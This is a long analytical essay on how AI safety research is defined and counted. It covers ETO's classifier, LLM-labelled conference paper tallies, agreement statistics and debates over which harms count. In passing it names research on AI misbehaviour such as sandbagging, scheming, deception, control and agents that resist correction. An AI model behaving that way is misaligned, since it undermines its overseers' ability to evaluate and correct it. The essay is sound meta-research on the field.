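Observatory staff couldn't read every AI paper, so they used their own decisions to develop a classifier. Precision and recall measure how well such a method works. Precision is the share of the papers it labels as safety research that really are, and recall is the share of all safety papers that it finds.

ETO's *Documentation* for its Merged Academic Corpus, a database of over 280 million scholarly articles, describes the process:

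1. Staff collected AI articles that might concern safety, including recent papers from relevant conferences and workshops. They read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 and marked each one as safety research or not.
2. They added 15,000 unmarked AI articles, then set aside 15% of the collection for developing rules, 15% for checking the result and 70% for training.
3. They developed 83 labelling functions, which are simple rules for guessing whether an article is about safety. Most looked for particular words, publication venues or dates, and 14 used groups of articles with similar wording. One such rule might pick out every abstract that mentions "adversarial examples".
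4. Software combined the rules' guesses into "weak" labels for the training articles, so called because some of them would be wrong.
5. Staff trained the classifier on the weak labels, checked it against the articles set aside for that purpose, and ran it on English-language AI articles in the database.

According to ETO, staff used only rules that reached at least 74% precision on the development articles. This saved them a lot of reading but made the results depend on their choice of keywords. The use of publication dates could also have inflated the measured growth if a rule treated recent articles as more likely to concern safety.

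### How accurate it is

The final classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. In a test set with 100 real safety articles, it would find about 80, miss about 20, and wrongly label about 29 other articles as safety research. It would report about 109 safety articles, which is close to the right total only because the two kinds of error partly cancel out.

People also found the definition difficult to apply. ETO had other CSET researchers independently label 256 of the articles, and the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, since two people who each marked 30% of articles at random would agree on 58% of them.

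The classifier's precision could be quite different on the whole AI literature. ETO's published scores imply that roughly three in ten of the test articles were safety research, whereas ETO estimates that about one in fifty AI articles are. When safety articles are rarer, wrongly labelled articles make up a larger share of the results. Suppose 150 out of 10,000 AI articles are about safety. If the classifier finds 120 of them and wrongly labels 1% of the rest as safety research, it will report about 220 safety articles, and only about 55% of those will be correct.

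### The counts

ETO first estimated that researchers published about 30,000 safety articles between 2017 and 2022. ETO's *The state of global AI research* puts all AI articles in that period at about 1.2 million, which makes the share closer to 2.5% than the reported 2%, though both counts are rounded. From 2017 to 2022, safety articles grew by 315% and all AI articles grew by 121%, so safety's share nearly doubled.

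| Period | Safety articles | Share with American authors | Share with Chinese authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | 40% | 12% |
| 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | 30% | 12% |
| 2019–2024 | About 56,000, calculated from country shares | 21% | 12% |

In its newest figures, ETO attributes 11,829 articles to the United States, 6,772 to China, 2,588 to Germany, 2,471 to the United Kingdom and 2,327 to India. Between 2019 and 2024, output grew by 66% in the United States, 365% in China and 1,481% in India. American authors account for 30% of the most highly cited articles, and Chinese authors for 16%.

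Much of the apparent steep fall in the American share in the table may come from changes to the data. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes corrections to authors' affiliations that lowered some publication counts, and the removal of a commercial source that had supplied about 7% of the publications. Comparing editions is therefore risky, even though the definition stayed the same.

The counts leave out articles published only in Chinese, so China's figures need particular care. Semafor reports that safety made up 5% of American AI papers from 2017 to 2021 but only 1% of Chinese ones. Some of that difference may be real, but the comparison covers only the English-language literature. ETO also warns that data for the latest two years may be substantially incomplete, and that the database misses research that companies and armed forces never publish.

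### How useful the broad definition is

ETO's definition is easier to apply than most because it gives explicit rules, with examples of work that falls on either side. Outsiders can also check the results in a separate public dataset. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the dataset gives the classifier's label for each article in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and is updated monthly. A company could look up its own papers there, for example.

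The breadth suits a public dashboard, since its users care about different harms. But the classifier also counts a lot of work that researchers concerned with the most advanced models wouldn't. Robert Bosch, a German engineering company that makes car parts, ranks eighth among companies, with 93 safety articles. That puts it ahead of Nvidia, while neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in ETO's top ten. Work on driver-assistance systems deserves attention because systems that fail in bad weather can kill people, but it offers little evidence about whether anyone can control a future AI agent. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* puts reliability, explainability and fairness in categories outside safety.

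ETO published its definition in June 2023, before most research on agents built from language models. The definition can still cover much of that research because it includes alignment, monitoring and control. The classifier is more likely than the definition to be out of date because its keywords come from older literature. It might miss a paper on "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does badly on a test, if the abstract contained none of the more familiar terms.

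Updating the classifier might not take much work. In *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) used a general-purpose language model to find papers on developing large language models. Their method needed far fewer hand-labelled examples than the usual approach and reached 88% precision and 100% recall on the test sample. Safety papers would probably be harder to identify, because people disagree more about what counts as safety research.

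A definition based on intended functions is also hard to apply to agents. A credit-scoring program has one job, but users may ask an office assistant to do almost anything. ETO's rules would count research on aligning the assistant with human intentions as safety, but not general gains in accuracy. Yet training a model to follow instructions more closely is one of the main ways to make it a better product, so a developer using the definition for its accounts could claim much of that training as safety research.

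The classifier would not work for such accounts, because it uses only published titles and abstracts. Staff could apply the definition to internal projects, but the company would write the project descriptions. A team that improved a model's accuracy could mention robustness in the summary, and an auditor who read only the summary could not tell whether the team had worked on robustness.

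## Narrower classifiers that count frontier safety papers

Large language models have made sorting research papers much less work. Researchers can write a definition in ordinary English and have a model apply it to every abstract, instead of labelling thousands of articles by hand as ETO's staff did. Three recent projects did this with papers from leading conferences. Two of them used a much narrower definition than ETO's, centred on the most capable AI systems.

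### The AI Safety Research Tracker

The group behind *How much of ML research is about AI safety* publishes its data on a website, the AI Safety Research Tracker. It covers all 55,794 papers that three machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted from 2019 to 2026, except that NeurIPS had not yet met in 2026. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract and chose one of four classes:

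- AI safety, meaning research on frontier models and misalignment;
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability;
- ethics and fairness;
- general capabilities.

The model put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, which the group describes as roughly a 25-fold increase. The model found only nine safety papers in 2019, and five more would have reduced the increase to about 16-fold. The rise from 1.5% in 2023 to 8.3% in 2026 is based on many more papers.

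The model also assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains. Four of them account for 73% of the papers: interpretability (657), alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298) and red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses (286). Only nine papers are about control, which means keeping an AI system from doing damage even if it tries to.

Most of the growth has come from people outside the established safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the group's list. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers the group could check had one, although it estimates that it misses about 10% of affiliations. Counting only papers from well-known safety teams would therefore miss most of the papers in the tracker.

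The tracker leaves out workshop papers, reports, blog posts and preprints, which are papers posted online without waiting for peer review. The group says that much safety research appears in these forms, and it presents its figures as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research. A company's experiments on deceptive models would not be counted if it published them only on its own website.

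The group also calls the border between safety and its neighbouring classes "inherently fuzzy". For example, a paper on a tool that detects when a chatbot's answer conflicts with signals inside the model probably belongs with truthfulness if its abstract is about hallucination, but could count as safety if the abstract is about deception. Readers can look up the classifier's reasoning for each paper and dispute it, but the group reports no test of the labels against human judgement. It also wanted to score each paper's relevance to threats to humanity's survival, but found that language models did this badly and that people sometimes disagreed with one another.

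### A narrow definition and a motivation gate

*Whose Safety?*, by Mírian Silva of Black in AI Safety & Ethics and Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute, examines whether safety research deals with harm to Black people. Silva and Oduro deliberately used the narrow definition that they consider dominant in AI companies' safety frameworks. That definition covers research on "aligning, interpreting, or securing highly capable systems" against dangers such as misalignment, misuse, loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction.

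The study covers 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted for their main programmes between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences focus on machine learning, three on language technology, and three on the ethics and social effects of AI. Like the tracker, the study has four classes, and each paper goes into only one. Written rules determine how to classify recurring borderline cases.

| Subject | Safety | Another class |
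|---|---|---|
| Social bias in language models | Papers that treat it mainly as a frontier safety problem, for example in red-teaming | All other papers (ethics) |
| Interpretability | General insight into how models reason, even from toy models | Explanations for the people a system affects (ethics) |
| Privacy | Attacks that extract data from large language models | Training methods that protect personal data (ethics) |
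| Resistance to malicious inputs | Large language models and AI agents | Narrow vision models (reliability) |

The definition covers a narrow range of harms but interpretability research of almost any kind, so a study of how a tiny network does arithmetic could qualify even if nobody would ever use that network.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash first screened every paper, with instructions to keep uncertain cases. This left 3,172 possible safety papers and 5,202 possible ethics papers. A later version of the same model then reread those papers with a much longer prompt and scored how central the safety or ethics concern was. A score of 1 meant a side note, 2 meant a goal as important as any other, and 3 meant the main goal. Silva and Oduro call this step the motivation gate. They dropped every paper that scored 1, which left 2,182 safety papers.

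The gate turns an intent criterion into a score that researchers can assign to thousands of papers. For example, an abstract about making models smaller would score 1 if it only mentions in passing that small models are easier to inspect. It would score 2 if the work aims equally at lower costs and easier inspection, and 3 if the work's only purpose is to let inspectors find hidden behaviour. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's test depends on whether a project aims to reduce harm, but it has no such scale.

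However, the gate measures only the motive that researchers give in a short summary. An author could probably move a paper from 1 to 2 by rewriting a sentence or two, and Ren and colleagues point out that researchers can have reasons to present their work as safety research.

The gate also greatly affects the measured growth. Safety's share of papers after the gate rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, about 13-fold. Silva and Oduro report that the share before the gate was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher in every year, which implies that it rose from at least 2% to about 8%, no more than fourfold. Both shares rose by about 6 points, so Silva and Oduro reasonably conclude that the upward trend doesn't depend on the gate.

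### What 85% agreement is worth

To check the labels, Silva and Oduro gave the same prompts to Gemma 4, a language model from a different family. On the motivation gate, the two models agreed about 85% of the time. That sounds high, but as with ETO's labels, some of the agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

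A kappa of 0 means that the raters agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agree.

Suppose two people each read 100 abstracts and each accept 80. If they chose at random, they would both accept about 64 and both reject about 4, so they would agree on about 68. If they agree on 85, they exceed chance by 17 out of a possible 32, so kappa is 17 ÷ 32, or 0.53. If each had accepted only 50, they would agree on about 50 by chance, and the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

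For the motivation gate, kappa was 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.61), which researchers usually call moderate agreement. The published figures imply that chance alone would produce about 72% agreement, because both models passed most papers. They also suggest that Gemma was more lenient, passing roughly nine papers in ten compared with about three-quarters for the study's own model. Gemma probably rejected fewer than half of the papers that the study's model rejected.

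The gate removed 990 of the 3,172 possible safety papers, so a more lenient model might have kept several hundred more.

The 0.46 may understate how well the models agree, because kappa can fall sharply when most papers get the same label, even if the raters rarely disagree. Silva and Oduro therefore also report Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and comes out at 0.79. One of them also read the 34 papers on which the models disagreed about the gate and sided with the study's model on 29. That supports the stricter total, although the reader had helped design the study and the check can't reveal papers that both models got wrong.

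The models agreed much better about subject matter. Kappa was 0.89 for whether to keep a paper at the screening stage and 0.83 for its broad group of subdomains. Language models, at least, seem better at telling what a paper is about than how much its authors care about safety. That favours a topic criterion for large counts, even though it can't separate projects with the same subject but different purposes.

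### Which findings follow from the definition

Safety overtook ethics in this count in 2025, with 1,282 papers to 1,213. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training made up 72% of the safety papers over the whole period. Only 28 of the 2,182 were mainly about the dangers that people most often cite when they call for safety research:

- 14 on scheming and deception;
- 11 on evaluations of dangerous capabilities;
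- 2 on control;
- 1 on biological risk.

These figures probably understate the amount of work. Each paper has only one primary subdomain, so a study of alignment training that also tests for deception might not appear among the 28. Silva and Oduro left out workshops and special tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where some evaluations of dangerous capabilities would naturally appear. Researchers may also have good reasons not to publish work on biological risk. The tracker has more papers in the same four subdomains, 101 or 4.3% of its safety total, partly because it includes 2026. That is still small for a field whose public case depends so heavily on catastrophe.

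Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, six of them only as a feature of a dataset, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. This is partly because the rule on social bias puts most research on racist outputs in the ethics class. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that the classification of race research as ethics is "partly true by construction", so they rely on three measures that they describe as independent of the class labels.

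The first is how often safety papers mention race at all. This depends partly on the rule on bias, which has already removed many of the papers most likely to mention race. A different rule could have produced a number much higher than eight from the same research.

The other two measures are stronger. Silva and Oduro looked at all 254 papers in either class that made race a substantial subject, and found that only three described the racial harm in the language of safety. Some of the others studied safety measures directly, finding for instance that filters for toxic language can harm speakers of African American English, but still presented this as a problem of ethics. The study's model knew each paper's class when it recorded the vocabulary, which may have influenced its judgement. But Gemma gave the same answer 96% of the time, and the human reader sided with the study's model in all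 11 disputed cases.

The last measure is where the papers appeared. Three ethics conferences published 55% of the papers focused on race but only 2.5% of all the papers in the study. The language model identified the papers about race but had no influence on which conferences accepted them, so this is good evidence that the separation exists in the research community as well as in the definition. Counting papers can't answer the moral question of whether safety research ought to include racial harm.

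Other contrasts in the study need the same care. Silva and Oduro found that 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. But they defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, and they did not count general references to catastrophic risk as mentions, so a large gap was almost certain. Their finding about research methods is less circular, because neither definition specifies methods. About 1% of safety papers included a study of people, compared with about 10% of ethics papers.

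### Keywords first, then a language model

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* uses a broader definition of safety. Dani Roytburg of Carnegie Mellon University and Beck Miller of Emory University studied whether safety and ethics researchers work together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, including workshop papers and demonstrations, and kept those that contained at least one term from their hand-made lists.

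The keywords alone were a poor filter. The safety list includes specific terms such as "reward hacking" and "loss of control", but also "testing" and "validation", which appear in all sorts of AI papers. In a trial on 225 papers with known labels, the safety list matched 91% of the safety papers, with a false-positive rate of 41%. The ethics list matched 80%, with a false-positive rate of 56%.

Roytburg and Miller therefore had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether each remaining paper was mainly about safety or ethics, which cut about 11,800 papers to 6,442. Their prompt described safety research as work that makes advanced systems robust and reliable and ensures they behave as intended. A new way to stop a chatbot producing harmful content would qualify, but protection against ordinary cyberattacks would not.

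They tested this step on 120 decisions and report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between two human annotators, based on 111 examples. Since 111 ÷ 120 is exactly 0.925, the figure may be raw agreement rather than kappa. If it is, and the annotators accepted a little over half the papers, as the model did, kappa would be about 0.85. That would still be much better than the result for the motivation gate, but these annotators had the easier task of deciding only whether a paper belonged to either field.

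The test doesn't validate the split between safety and ethics, which was based on keywords. Each paper's score was the share of its safety and ethics keywords that were safety keywords. Papers that scored 1 were classed as "pure" safety (44.6% of papers), those that scored 0 as "pure" ethics (45.9%), and the rest as mixed (9.5%).

An abstract with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75, so deleting the ethics keyword could change the paper's classification from mixed to pure safety. A study of why a skin-cancer program makes more mistakes on dark skin could also count as pure safety if its abstract used "distributional shift" and none of the ethics terms.

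Labels this crude may be good enough for the study's main purpose of mapping who writes papers with whom. Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations take place within one community. The yearly totals are less useful for measuring growth. They fall from 1,871 papers in 2024 to 1,275 in 2025, at least partly because the study doesn't include the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML.

### Why similar shares are weak confirmation

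The two narrow counts produce very similar results. The table compares the tracker's three conferences with the ten in *Whose Safety?*.

| Year | Safety share, three conferences | Safety share, ten conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 2021–2022 | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 6.4% |

The two studies come from separate teams, but they have too much in common for their results to be strong confirmation of each other. About 59% of the papers in *Whose Safety?* come from the tracker's three conferences. Both projects used DeepSeek models, gave them only titles and abstracts, and had them choose from four classes, with nearly the same names in each project. If DeepSeek's models tend to treat any paper on the inner workings of a network as safety research, both counts will be too high by a similar amount.

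The agreement shows that the result is repeatable, so someone who uses a similar prompt on similar papers will probably get a similar share. That is useful for tracking a trend, but the agreement is little evidence that the definition is right or that the models apply it as a careful human reader would. The check with Gemma only partly addresses this, because Gemma comes from a different model family but followed the same instructions.

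Studies can also find similar shares of safety papers while counting very different papers. Roytburg and Miller's pure safety papers make up 2.8% of everything they collected, and Silva and Oduro's safety papers make up 3.1% of theirs. Silva and Oduro also compared the studies paper by paper, matching 4,317 papers by title, conference and year and looking at how their own screening stage had classified each one.

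| Roytburg and Miller's class | Papers | Screened as ethics | Screened as safety | Screened as reliability | Screened as general AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

The studies mostly agree about ethics, but only 27.3% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller classed as safety count as safety under the narrower definition. Silva and Oduro attribute the difference to the broader study including robustness, uncertainty, verification and explainability. They suggest that readers who prefer the broad definition add the reliability class to safety. That would raise the overlap only to about 58%, because nearly a third of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers are in the general class. Silva and Oduro say that those papers use safety vocabulary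 in another sense, for example in "conservative" reinforcement learning, where a system avoids relying on actions it has little data about.

The comparison starts from Roytburg and Miller's papers, so it doesn't show how many frontier safety papers their keywords missed. Comparing the tracker and *Whose Safety?* paper by paper in a similar way would be more informative than their matching percentages. Having people outside both teams read a random sample of the abstracts, including those on which every model agreed, would be more informative still.

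## Defining safety research by its aim, and the dispute over which harms count

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for defining safety research by its purpose. Their test, the Safety Conception, counts any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. Such a test may be hard to apply consistently. The language models in *Whose Safety?* usually agreed on what a paper was about, but agreed much less on how central safety was to its authors' purpose.

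Under this definition, a project's aim decides whether it counts as safety research, and every kind of harm qualifies. Most of the public dispute is about which harms count, but anyone tallying safety research would find it harder to judge a project's aim.

### The argument for including every harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini begin with a mismatch between how people define AI safety and what they treat as part of it. Wikipedia's article, for example, describes a field that tries to prevent accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences of AI, then adds that it is particularly concerned with existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. In an overview of the field, the researcher Samuel Bowman used "AI safety" interchangeably with "AGI safety", which usually refers to work on systems at least as capable as people. As a result, Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue,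 researchers often treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal.

Their examples show that the narrow usage exists, but not how common it is, since they didn't survey researchers. In some examples, a writer who says "AGI safety" may also just be naming one branch of a larger field.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which definition would be best to have, an approach philosophers call conceptual engineering. They want a definition that explains why the field's typical projects belong together and helps to reduce harm from AI.

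A philosopher who asks whether any highly capable agent would have reasons to seek power seems to have little in common with an engineer who writes software to detect unusual inputs. Their shared aim of preventing harm explains why both work on AI safety. A definition limited to future catastrophes explains this less well, because most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and the same methods can reduce small harms and large ones. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because their training data contained both.

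Harding and Kirk-Giannini also reject the idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in systems such as aircraft and works out how to control them. That definition would exclude the philosopher, along with proposals such as licences for large training runs, even if they greatly reduced harm.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini test the definitions against the second purpose by imagining three research communities. The first chooses projects and expert advisers solely by how much they are likely to reduce harm from AI. The second considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, and the third considers only engineering methods. Because any such restriction will sometimes lead a community to pass over a more useful project, Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the first community to prevent the most harm.

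This step is weaker, because the first community has good judgement as well as a broad definition. A real community with the same definition might prioritise harms that are easy to measure, such as a face-recognition system's error rates for different groups, over a catastrophe that nobody has yet seen. A separate category with its own budget might then prevent more harm overall. In reply to a similar worry, Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that work on catastrophes would keep its priority if it deserved it, and that they suspect it doesn't. Their suspicion is a judgement about the evidence and doesn't follow from their definition.

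### Why some fairness work may not count

Under the Safety Conception, fairness research counts as safety research when it aims to stop AI systems from harming people through discrimination. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers who study social harms and those who study catastrophic harms to publish in the same places, and say that AI companies shouldn't have separate ethics and safety teams.

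But Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't count all research on AI's moral problems as safety research. Suppose a bank's software rejects a loan application. A project to find and remove racial bias in the software aims to prevent harm. A tool that explains the decision so that the applicant can challenge it may instead aim to respect her right to understand how the bank treated her, and they say such work doesn't necessarily aim to reduce harm. They also leave out much research on whether the people who control AI hold their power legitimately, and on how AI could improve life, for instance through new forms of political representation.

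They add that researchers still dispute whether anyone can measure fairness at all, which affects whether fairness work can be a form of harm reduction. A company that followed the Safety Conception would therefore have to ask what each fairness project was for before adding it to its safety total.

### The case for a narrower boundary

AI companies already use a narrow boundary in their frontier safety frameworks, which set out the model abilities that should trigger extra safeguards. According to *Whose Safety?*, most of these frameworks focus on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The exceptions include Nvidia's framework, which covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", and the one from Cohere, which sells language models to businesses.

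One argument for this boundary is that some harms are irreversible. *AI alignment topics*, Paul Christiano's description of research he wanted to fund, limited funding to risks from AI "having irreversible unintended effects on society's trajectory" and excluded short-term problems. If a hiring program discriminates, its owner can withdraw it, and a court may order compensation for some of the victims. Neither remedy would be possible if people permanently lost control of powerful AI systems.

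Irreversible harms also require a higher standard of safety. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Andrew Critch (2020) imagined an operation that AI systems perform a million times and that must never cause a disaster. To be 55% sure that all million would be safe, people would need to be about 99.99994% sure of each one. Testing a system a few thousand times and fixing whatever goes wrong could not provide that confidence.

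Max Tegmark, who helped write the first Singapore Consensus, draws a stronger conclusion about priorities. Silva and Oduro quote him as saying that other issues will stop mattering once everyone is extinct. They reply that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who defines it, and that anti-Black racism, which people used to justify slavery and colonialism, counts as one. But Tegmark's point is about extinction, and a harm can be catastrophic without being irreversible in the way extinction is.

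Neglectedness is another argument for the narrow boundary. Critch expects companies to pay for robustness research in any case, because they can't sell unreliable products. He gave ten research areas scores that he called entirely subjective, including these six:

| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect expected in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
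| Robustness in unfamiliar conditions | 1/10 | 5/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 |
| Learning people's preferences | 1/10 | 5/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| Theory of agents and their decisions | 3/10 | 9/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 |
| Fairness | 6/10 | 7/10 | 3/10 | 2/10 |
| Interpretability | 8/10 | 8/10 | 6/10 | 2/10 |
| Accountability | 8/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 |

Critch judged fairness research by its value for preventing extinction or something comparably bad, and still rated it far above work on learning people's preferences, which is close to what many people mean by alignment. He argued that fairness research responds to public demands on AI companies, and that companies find it harder to dismiss a demand as impossible once researchers show it can be met. He thought this makes AI easier to govern in general. If he is right, defining safety research as work that reduces catastrophic risk wouldn't exclude all fairness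 work.

Critch also wanted to keep the term "AI safety" broad. He used it for everything from self-driving cars to superintelligence, and used "AI existential safety" for the part he cared about most. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would still object if this distinction created a separate discipline, because they think the division itself is harmful, whatever it is called.

Christiano also warned in *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* that companies might use alignment methods to make their products extremely cautious and inoffensive, and that people annoyed by those products might turn against alignment research as a whole. Stephen Casper agreed with the warning in *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, but rejected the idea that work on existential safety is separate from work on present problems. Casper later helped write both editions of the Singapore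 Consensus, which list the two kinds of work together.

A broad category can also hide a decline in the work that some readers care about most. Suppose a developer has 100 people working on bias, privacy and reliability, and ten working on how to keep control of AI agents. It moves five of the ten to product development and hires 20 people to make its chatbot invent fewer facts. Its broad safety total rises from 110 to 125, although the number of people working on control has halved.

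Harding and Kirk-Giannini warn that a narrow definition also has a weakness, because if safety means only preventing future catastrophes, developers can talk about safety while resisting regulation that would reduce harm now.

### What safety researchers have published

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) tried to settle part of this dispute in *AI Safety for Everyone* by looking at the research. They argue that equating AI safety with existential risk may exclude researchers who work on AI safety for other reasons, mislead the public, and lead people who doubt the existential threat to resist safety measures.

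A search of two large indexes of mostly peer-reviewed research on 1 November 2023 found 2,666 papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". Following references from 11 influential works added another 117. Screening the titles and abstracts, then the full texts, left 383 papers.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group concerned noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled data that makes a system less accurate. The second largest concerned a lack of monitoring, which includes the difficulty of understanding how models reach their answers. The smallest group, undesirable behaviour, contained work on agents that modify themselves or resist correction, and the few papers that directly discuss existential risk. They conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on technological safety in fields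 such as aviation, and that existential risk is only part of it.

The review shows that many researchers have worked on AI safety without any concern for human extinction, but its search terms probably contributed to this result. In machine learning, "robust" often describes a method that handles noisy data well, so a search for that word was bound to find many papers on noise. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also excluded online forums such as LessWrong, where people worried about existential risk publish much of their work, and they acknowledge that this makes the picture incomplete. They had no search terms for fairness or bias, so their results are stronger evidence for counting ordinary engineering as AI safety than for counting ethics.

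Their screening also relied on researchers' aims. They dropped any paper whose stated motivation didn't include a clear need for safe AI algorithms. They also dropped papers that were too specific to one application, and later explained that this would exclude a study of safe AI for electrical grids. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count that study if its aim was to prevent blackouts caused by AI.

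### Four ways of handling the split

In a larger study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared safety research directly with ethics research. They took 1,770 papers from two AI ethics conferences. For safety, they added 1,397 papers, found through 35 laboratories and other groups and through individual researchers, to the 383 from their review. They describe four ways in which people deal with the tension between the two fields:

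- **Radical confrontation:** People try to discredit the other side.
- **Disengagement:** They avoid the disagreement, for example by saying that they prefer to concentrate on technical work.
- **Compartmentalised coexistence:** Each side follows its own agenda, and the two may share a conference without discussing how their work interacts.
- **Critical bridging:** They state their disagreements openly and cooperate where their problems overlap.

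Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend critical bridging, but only for shared research problems. The ones they found include unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and the difficulty of explaining what models do. They leave differences in moral and political outlook to later work.

Their findings only partly support the argument that the two fields need separate categories because they use different methods. Ethics researchers often involve the people whom a system affects, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers study how to monitor a model's written reasoning, while the ethics papers contained no such work. But both fields try to explain how models reach their decisions, so the method alone wouldn't identify a project's field. Ethics researchers mainly want explanations so that they can hold someone accountable when a system fails, while safety researchers want to prevent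 the failure.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assigned each paper to a field according to where they found it, so some of the differences may reflect differences between conferences and laboratories. One of them labelled all 3,550 papers from titles and abstracts alone. They say their methods can't fully capture "nuances of normative intent", but the Safety Conception requires an assessor to identify intent.

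### Intent as an accounting rule

An intent criterion is useful for accounting because failed research still counts. If a team spends a year on a method for detecting deception and the method doesn't work, the company has still made an effort to improve safety. An assessor can also classify a project before it has results, and the criterion covers subjects that nobody has yet added to a list.

The main difficulty is that researchers describe their own aims, and may honestly describe them differently to different readers. In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and three colleagues published a list of promising safety research areas in a paper for academics. He later explained that much of that audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. In an online series on "pragmatic AI safety", he and a co-author presented many of the same areas as ways to reduce that risk. An assessor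 asking whether this research aimed to prevent catastrophes could get a different answer from each version.

Many projects also have several aims. Suppose a developer spends $2 million teaching a medical chatbot to recognise questions unlike any in its training data and pass them to a nurse. The project plan says this will prevent dangerous answers, so that hospitals will be willing to buy the product. Two assessors could read this plan and honestly disagree about whether the $2 million counts as safety research. One includes it because the plan aims to protect patients. The other excludes it because protecting patients is only a means to the company's real goal of selling the chatbot.

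Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow a project to belong to more than one field, but they don't say whether a goal counts if it is only a step towards another. The first assessor's reading is more natural, because a project can aim to protect patients even if the company also profits. But under that reading, much product development would count as safety research, since mistakes by medical, financial or driving software can easily hurt people. The second reading would exclude most of the safety work that companies do for commercial reasons. People on the same project may also have different goals, as when a researcher joins to protect patients and her manager approves it to increase sales.

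A project with good aims may also do little good. In the comments on Critch's essay, Critch and Christiano disagreed about whether this was true of robustness research. Critch thought that companies release a system once it is reliable enough. On that view, if hospitals required the chatbot to answer safely 99% of the time, the research might let the company launch a year earlier, but the chatbot would be no safer for patients. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. The research could then lead the company to launch a slower but safer chatbot.

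Both men were mainly concerned with large-scale risks, but they disagreed about how companies make decisions. Critch didn't consider the research dangerous, but he thought it had little direct value for humanity's long-term future. The project would meet the intent criterion whichever of them was right. That is acceptable in a measure of effort, but readers might easily mistake the total for a measure of how much safer AI has become. Nor can we tell from a project's stated aims whether the work also makes models more capable.

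### Which disagreements a standard could avoid

Part of this dispute is about values. People who agree on every fact about AI could still disagree about how much weight to give current discrimination compared with a small chance of extinction, or about whose suffering makes an event a catastrophe.

Other parts of the dispute are factual, though the evidence is thin. They include whether findings from today's models will apply to much more capable ones, and whether companies would pay for robustness research without outside pressure. Researchers could also study whether fairness work makes AI easier to govern, as Critch believes. At present his case rests on his own scores, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini's rests partly on imagined research communities.

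A reporting standard could avoid the dispute over values by giving separate figures for different harms. Suppose a developer has 100 safety researchers, of whom 30 work on catastrophic risks, 50 on other harms, and 20 on general methods that could help with either. Someone who accepts the Safety Conception can use the full 100. Someone who cares only about catastrophes can use a figure between 30 and 50, depending on how much of the work on general methods they consider relevant. The general category would probably be large, because interpretability alone makes up 35% of the safety papers in *Whose Safety?*, and much of it isn't tied to a particular harm.

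Separate figures could encourage the kind of coexistence that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh criticise, in which problems that concern both groups get too little attention. For example, a content filter that blocks harmless messages written in African American English is a problem for both safety and fairness. A standard could let a project on this problem carry both labels while counting its cost only once.

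Separate figures wouldn't help with the medical chatbot, though, because the two assessors would have to agree on whether it was safety research before anyone could assign its $2 million to a type of harm.

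## Testing whether safety work also makes models more capable

Under the differential-impact criterion, assessors classify a project by its results, which outsiders might be able to check. Suppose two assessors disagree about why a company trained its medical chatbot. If the training made the chatbot safer and changed little else, the project looks like safety research whatever the company's motives. If it mainly made the chatbot better at medicine, the project looks more like capabilities research.

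### The balance between safety and capability

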